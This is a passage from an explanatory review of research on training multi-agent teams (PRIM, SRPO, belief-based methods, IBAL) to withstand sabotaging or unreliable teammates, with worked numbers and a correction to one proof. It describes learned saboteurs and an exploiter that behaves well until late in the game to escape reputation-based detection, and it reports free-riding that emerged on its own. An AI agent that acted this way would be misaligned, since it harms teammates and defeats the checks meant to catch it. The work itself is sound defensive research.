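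The researchers set λ to 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in the Explosion kitchen, where mixing ingredients costs 100,000 points. The power figures are totals over an episode, one for each agent:

| Training | Ordinary kitchen: return | Ordinary kitchen: power | Explosion: return | Explosion: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
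| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 and 71 | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, PRIM reduced the cooks' power by more than half and the return by a tenth, to 94. That is about the discounted value of eight soups, so both cooks had probably moved to their private pots. Each still had some power because it could neglect its own soup.

In Explosion, PRIM reduced the power about a thousandfold for the same loss of return. SBPR didn't remove the danger. With λ at 0.0001 and 105 steps per episode, a bad action occurs in only about one episode in 95, so the agents don't encounter one in most training episodes. Under some technical settings the agents ignored power, while under others they avoided the explosion by working as a less productive assembly line. When the researchers used an adversary that always pressed "interact", the agents became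 safe but their return fell to 65.5. Li and Dennis explain that the learned adversary, by contrast, is harmless at first, which gives the agents time to learn the task.

These results show how much harm an agent could do to each team. Li and Dennis did not test the trained teams with a persistent saboteur, so it is unclear how much of the protection would remain after several deviations in a row.

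### What λ stands for

Li and Dennis also relate their objective to an ordinary game with an occasional adversary. With probability p, the adversary controls one teammate for a single step, chosen at random from the episode's T steps. They state that when p = λ, every set of policies has the same value in this game as under their objective. Their proof works backwards from the final step, but its last line does not follow when the episode has more than one step.

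Just before that line in the proof, power at the present step has a weight of λ/T and all later power has a weight of λ(1 − λ/T). In the stated objective, both have a weight of λ. The proof and the objective agree for a single step, where T = 1 and there is no later power. With T = 105 and λ = 0.25, the weights in the proof are about 0.002 for the present step and 0.249 for later power.

The value of the adversarial game can be worked out directly. The adversary strikes at each step with probability p/T, so the expected loss is

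(p/T) Σₜ power(i, j | sₜ, π)

To match the objective, the probability p would have to equal λT. That value is about 0.01 in Explosion but 26 in the ordinary kitchen, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The mistake doesn't affect PRIM's results, because PRIM works with the stated objective, not the adversarial game. But it does undermine the printed proof that there is always a set of policies in which no agent can improve its own objective. A weaker version can still be proved. If each agent chooses its action in one state at a time and takes all later behaviour as given, its objective is concave in the probabilities it assigns to its actions, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

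The corrected calculation also suggests that λ is roughly the chance of a worst-case action at any given step. A value of 0.25 prepares the cooks for about 26 such actions per episode. PRIM lost 10.5 points and reduced power by an average of 129, so it is worthwhile when λ is above 10.5/129, or 0.08. That means more than eight worst-case actions per episode, if they come at random moments. In Explosion, the same calculation gives a threshold of about one worst-case action in 170 episodes.

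Losing a tenth of the reward is therefore a lot to give up for protection against random faults in the ordinary kitchen, but little in Explosion. The calculation is different for a saboteur that chooses when to act. The sum over all steps includes many at which it could do little harm, but it needs only the one step when it stands in front of the near pot with a tomato.

### Preparing for a partner that gets worse

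A partner may change its behaviour for much longer than one step. An agent could prepare for this by assuming that its partner always does its worst, but it would then refuse almost all cooperation. Qu and colleagues use a less extreme assumption, which they call strategic risk aversion. During training, an imaginary adversary can change the partner's behaviour, but it pays a penalty for moving away from what the partner normally does. Agent i maximises

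min over p of { Uᵢ(xᵢ, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, x₋ᵢ) }

where xᵢ gives the probabilities of the agent's own actions, x₋ᵢ those of its partner's, and p the probabilities the adversary puts in their place. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when p matches the partner's normal behaviour and grows as p favours actions the partner rarely takes. The number τ is the degree of risk aversion. When it is close to zero, the adversary has to copy the partner, and when it is very large, the adversary can do almost anything.

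Suppose that in the kitchen with four outcomes, where the private pot always yields eight soups, the partner adds the wrong ingredient to the shared pot 5% of the time. With τ = 1, the adversary raises this rate to 51%, and the shared pot is worth 8.33 soups after its penalty, so the cook still uses it. With τ = 2, the adversary raises the rate to 95%, and the shared pot is worth 7.48, so the cook switches to the private pot.

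The method protects less against rarer mistakes. If the partner adds the wrong ingredient once in a thousand times, the shared pot is worth 8.83 even with τ = 2. If the partner never adds it, the penalty for considering that action is infinite, so the cook ignores it. Qu and colleagues add a reward, weighted by ε, for keeping some randomness in agents' behaviour, which gives every action at least a small probability. But the objective still offers the least protection against actions that a loyal partner almost never takes, and a saboteur may take those actions.

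### Free-riders and their private costs

In Qu and colleagues' games, each agent loses reward for its own effort, so it has a reason to leave the work to its partner. In one example, both players receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4. If the partner is sure to work, an agent gets 1 by doing nothing and 0.6 by working. If the partner might stop, the agent could get 0 by doing nothing, but working still guarantees 0.6. A risk-averse agent therefore has more reason to work.

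Qu and colleagues prove a general version for two players with the same options and costs. They measure free-riding by δ, the difference between the two players' expected costs. No equilibrium has a difference greater than δ if

τ > 2(ε log n + v)(c_max − c_min)² / (ε²δ²)

where n is the number of actions, v is an upper limit on how much payoffs can vary, and c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest costs. As τ grows, both players come closer to maximising their worst-case payoff. With enough randomness in their behaviour, only one strategy does this, and it is the same for both, so their efforts must become similar.

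The guarantee requires very high risk aversion. In the example above, with ε = 0.2, τ must exceed about 1,230 to ensure that the players' costs differ by no more than 0.1. The main experiments succeeded with τ set to 10 or 20, which is evidence that the method works far below the proven threshold, but the theorem doesn't explain that success.

SRPO, an algorithm for larger tasks, gives each agent an adversary network to practise with. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward while staying close to the real partners' current behaviour. In a small Overcooked-style grid, the team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent lost 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 runs of ordinary training, one agent in the pair learned to avoid moving and let the other do the work. Two of these free-riders did badly when paired together. With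 SRPO, both agents contributed, the team earned more, and its performance barely changed with unfamiliar partners.

Nobody told the agents to free-ride, so this harm arose on its own, though the private costs explain why. The free-riders didn't ruin anyone's work, and the grid had no wrong ingredient they could have added to do so.

Penalties for each agent's own effort also explain how more cautious agents can score higher. Qu and colleagues describe two robots that push an object towards a target. Both lose points if the object misses the target, and each also loses points for the force it uses. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, so the object stops two thirds of the way there. With τ and ε both set to 1, each supplies 40% and the object gets 80% of the way. If the distance is one unit and losses due to randomness are left out, each robot's loss, including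 the penalty for effort, falls from 0.111 to 0.100. Raising τ almost to 2 brings the object close to the target, but the extra effort increases the loss to 0.125.

Under a purely shared reward, the best policies already give every agent the highest possible score, so risk aversion can't improve on them. A weaker claim might still hold, that risk aversion helps agents leave a poor equilibrium they reached in training.

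Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned pairs of small language models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) to solve school mathematics problems by debating their answers. They counted a problem as correct only if both models ended with the right answer. When they paired models of different sizes, SRPO improved accuracy in all six combinations, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest improvement was from 71.0% to 84.8%. With SRPO, more of the debates that began with one right and one wrong answer ended with both models right.

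With an untrained Llama model as the partner, the fine-tuned models' own accuracy was 1.7 to 8.5 points higher than with ordinary training. The partner made honest mistakes, so the results show resistance to bad advice, but a saboteur could give bad advice more persuasively.

### Working out who is an ally

SRPO's agents treat every partner with the same caution, regardless of its past behavior. Li and colleagues, who introduced the Byzantine teammate to this field, instead train agents that start with a probability that each teammate is Byzantine and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation.

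Suppose a cook believes there is a 10% chance that its partner is a saboteur. A loyal partner adds the wrong ingredient 5% of the time and a saboteur does so half the time. The cook's belief and the value of the shared pot would change as follows:

| What the cook has seen | Chance that the partner is a saboteur | Average soups from the shared pot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 8.7 |
| One wrong ingredient | 53% | 8.1 |
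| Two wrong ingredients in a row | 92% | 7.6 |

The private pot yields eight soups, so the cook should move there after the second wrong ingredient. If it never revised its belief about its partner, it would stay at the shared pot and average 7.5 soups with a saboteur. Treating every partner as a saboteur would limit it to eight soups even with a loyal partner, with whom the shared pot yields 8.85.

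Game theorists call a policy based only on the starting probabilities *ex ante* and one based on updated beliefs *ex interim*. Li and colleagues prove that in the long run the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* policy against the worst adversary, because the beliefs approach the truth. The proof requires the saboteur to reveal itself, so it does not apply to one that holds back until a single harmful moment.

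Bayes' rule also requires information about how loyal and hostile (Byzantine) teammates would act, which an agent in use lacks. The researchers therefore train a network to estimate which teammates are hostile from an agent's past observations. They choose the hostile teammate during training, so they can check the network's estimates against the correct answer. They assume that each episode has only one hostile teammate.

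In their StarCraft test, four Marines fought three. The researchers took over each of the four in turn and trained it to harm the already trained team as much as possible. Under attack, the team trained with beliefs stayed close to the maximum reward of 20, about as well as a team that was told who the saboteur was. Without an attack, it did as well as an ordinary team. A comparison team trained against the same kind of attacker, but without beliefs, was easier to mislead. In one battle, the saboteur moved forward, and two injured Marines mistook this for help and retreated, leaving a weaker teammate to be killed.

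Another test used a foraging game in which four players collect food that may take several of them to lift. Compared with earlier methods, using beliefs improved results by an average of 25.5% in StarCraft and 5.9% in foraging across learned saboteurs, random teammates, distorted observations and attacks trained on other teams. These results were encouraging in 2023, but the attacker is unusually easy to identify when a team has four members and exactly one attacker.

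*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) trains agents for a six-player game in which each player can claim a resource or leave it to others. If several claim it, part of the resource is wasted and they split the rest. The agents estimate the number of free-riders from past claims, and they train against a growing collection of earlier exploiters. When nobody was free-riding, they wasted at most about 2% of the resource. A new exploiter trained against the finished team took 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share, compared with six times when the others always gave way.

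That exploiter learned to behave well for the first three quarters of the game and then make most of its claims in the last quarter, when the others had little time to respond. Players in this game have separate payoffs, so the figures don't apply to teams with a shared reward. The same strategy could still work against such teams, because any team that judges its members by their past behaviour is vulnerable to a member that behaves well until late in the task.

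### Practising with broken teamwork

In adversarial training, researchers attack a team while it is learning so that it regularly experiences the situations sabotage causes. The team may learn to resist only the attacks it has practised against. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by attacking cooperation in general.

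IBAL randomly divides the team into two groups at the start of each training episode and disrupts the connection between them. It measures this connection by mutual information, which is how much one group's actions reveal about what the other group sees or does. The attack hides the observations that reveal the most to each group about the other. It also replaces some of the smaller group's actions with the ones least related to what the larger group is doing. In StarCraft, this often makes a unit retreat when it should be helping. As the team improves, the method replaces actions more often.

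Lee and colleagues compared IBAL with eight other training methods in six StarCraft battles. One of them trained teams against the Wolfpack attack, which disrupts one unit and then the teammates that respond to it. The table gives the average percentage of battles won, calculated from their results for each battle:

| Training | No attack | Random interference | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack | One unit disabled |
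|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (QMIX) | 97 | 72 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
| Against Wolfpack | 98 | 85 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
| IBAL | 99 | 89 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

Training against the Wolfpack attack protected teams well from it but hardly at all from the new attack. IBAL protected teams from both, although Wolfpack-trained teams did slightly better against Wolfpack. The last column is the most persuasive, because neither method trained teams with a unit missing from the start.

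That column also changes the likely explanation for the defeats of Lin and colleagues' team in battles with two Stalkers and three Zealots. With one unit disabled in these battles, Lee and colleagues' ordinary team won none, but the IBAL team won 82%. Four units can evidently beat five if they have learned to fight without the missing one. Much of the damage in Lin and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from teammates that could not adapt, rather than from being outnumbered five to four. Some losses remain hard to avoid, since the IBAL team won only 25% of battles with one of three Marines disabled.

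IBAL did not noticeably reduce performance when nobody interfered. In a newer version of the benchmark, with random teams and starting positions, teams trained with it won more of these undisturbed battles than teams trained with the other methods tested. In one of three scenarios, they won 78%, compared with 61% for ordinary training. Practising in disrupted situations may also prepare a team for ordinary variation.

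The method needs careful settings because the team cannot learn the task if the attacked group is too large. The tests also don't show what would happen if a saboteur trained specifically against the finished IBAL team. The interaction-breaking attack is designed to reduce the connection between groups, and the action that does this may not be the one that harms the team most.

### Choosing a method by the saboteur it assumes

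The methods prepare agents for different kinds of bad teammate and have different costs:

| Method | Deviation it assumes | What training needs | Cost when nobody deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | One worst-case action, then normal behaviour | A simulator that can return to an earlier moment | About 10% of the reward in both kitchens |
| SRPO | Lasting but limited changes in a partner's behaviour | An adversary network and about twice the training time | A small loss in a game of tag, none in the Overcooked-style grid |
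| Beliefs about teammates | One unknown member hostile for the whole episode | Practice attacks with known culprits | No clear loss |
| IBAL | Groups that can't see or support each other | Estimates of mutual information and a suitable attack strength | No clear loss in StarCraft |

The performance losses in the last column depend on the tasks as well as the methods. In Li and Dennis's kitchen, the most productive routine is also the riskiest, so a safer team has to give up some productivity. In StarCraft, a team that has learned to fight without one of its members can still use that member when it is reliable. None of these studies tested all four methods on the same task, so the table can't show that IBAL loses less performance than PRIM.

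The timing of the harm matters more than these differences in the methods' drawbacks. Beliefs about teammates help against a saboteur that misbehaves repeatedly, because each bad action helps the others respond to the next. They don't help if the first bad action causes an explosion. PRIM can reduce that danger in advance because it penalizes an agent for being exposed to a partner, even if that partner has never misbehaved, but only if the simulator includes the harmful action and its consequences.

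A team could also combine the methods, using PRIM's penalty to limit its exposure to irreversible harm and beliefs to decide whom to rely on for everything else. In the kitchen, a cook could keep using the shared pot for ordinary soup while its partner seemed reliable, but would never use it for chemicals that explode when mixed. Li and Dennis suggest combining their approach with methods for working with unknown teammates, especially when agents have to decide whom to trust, but leave this to future work.
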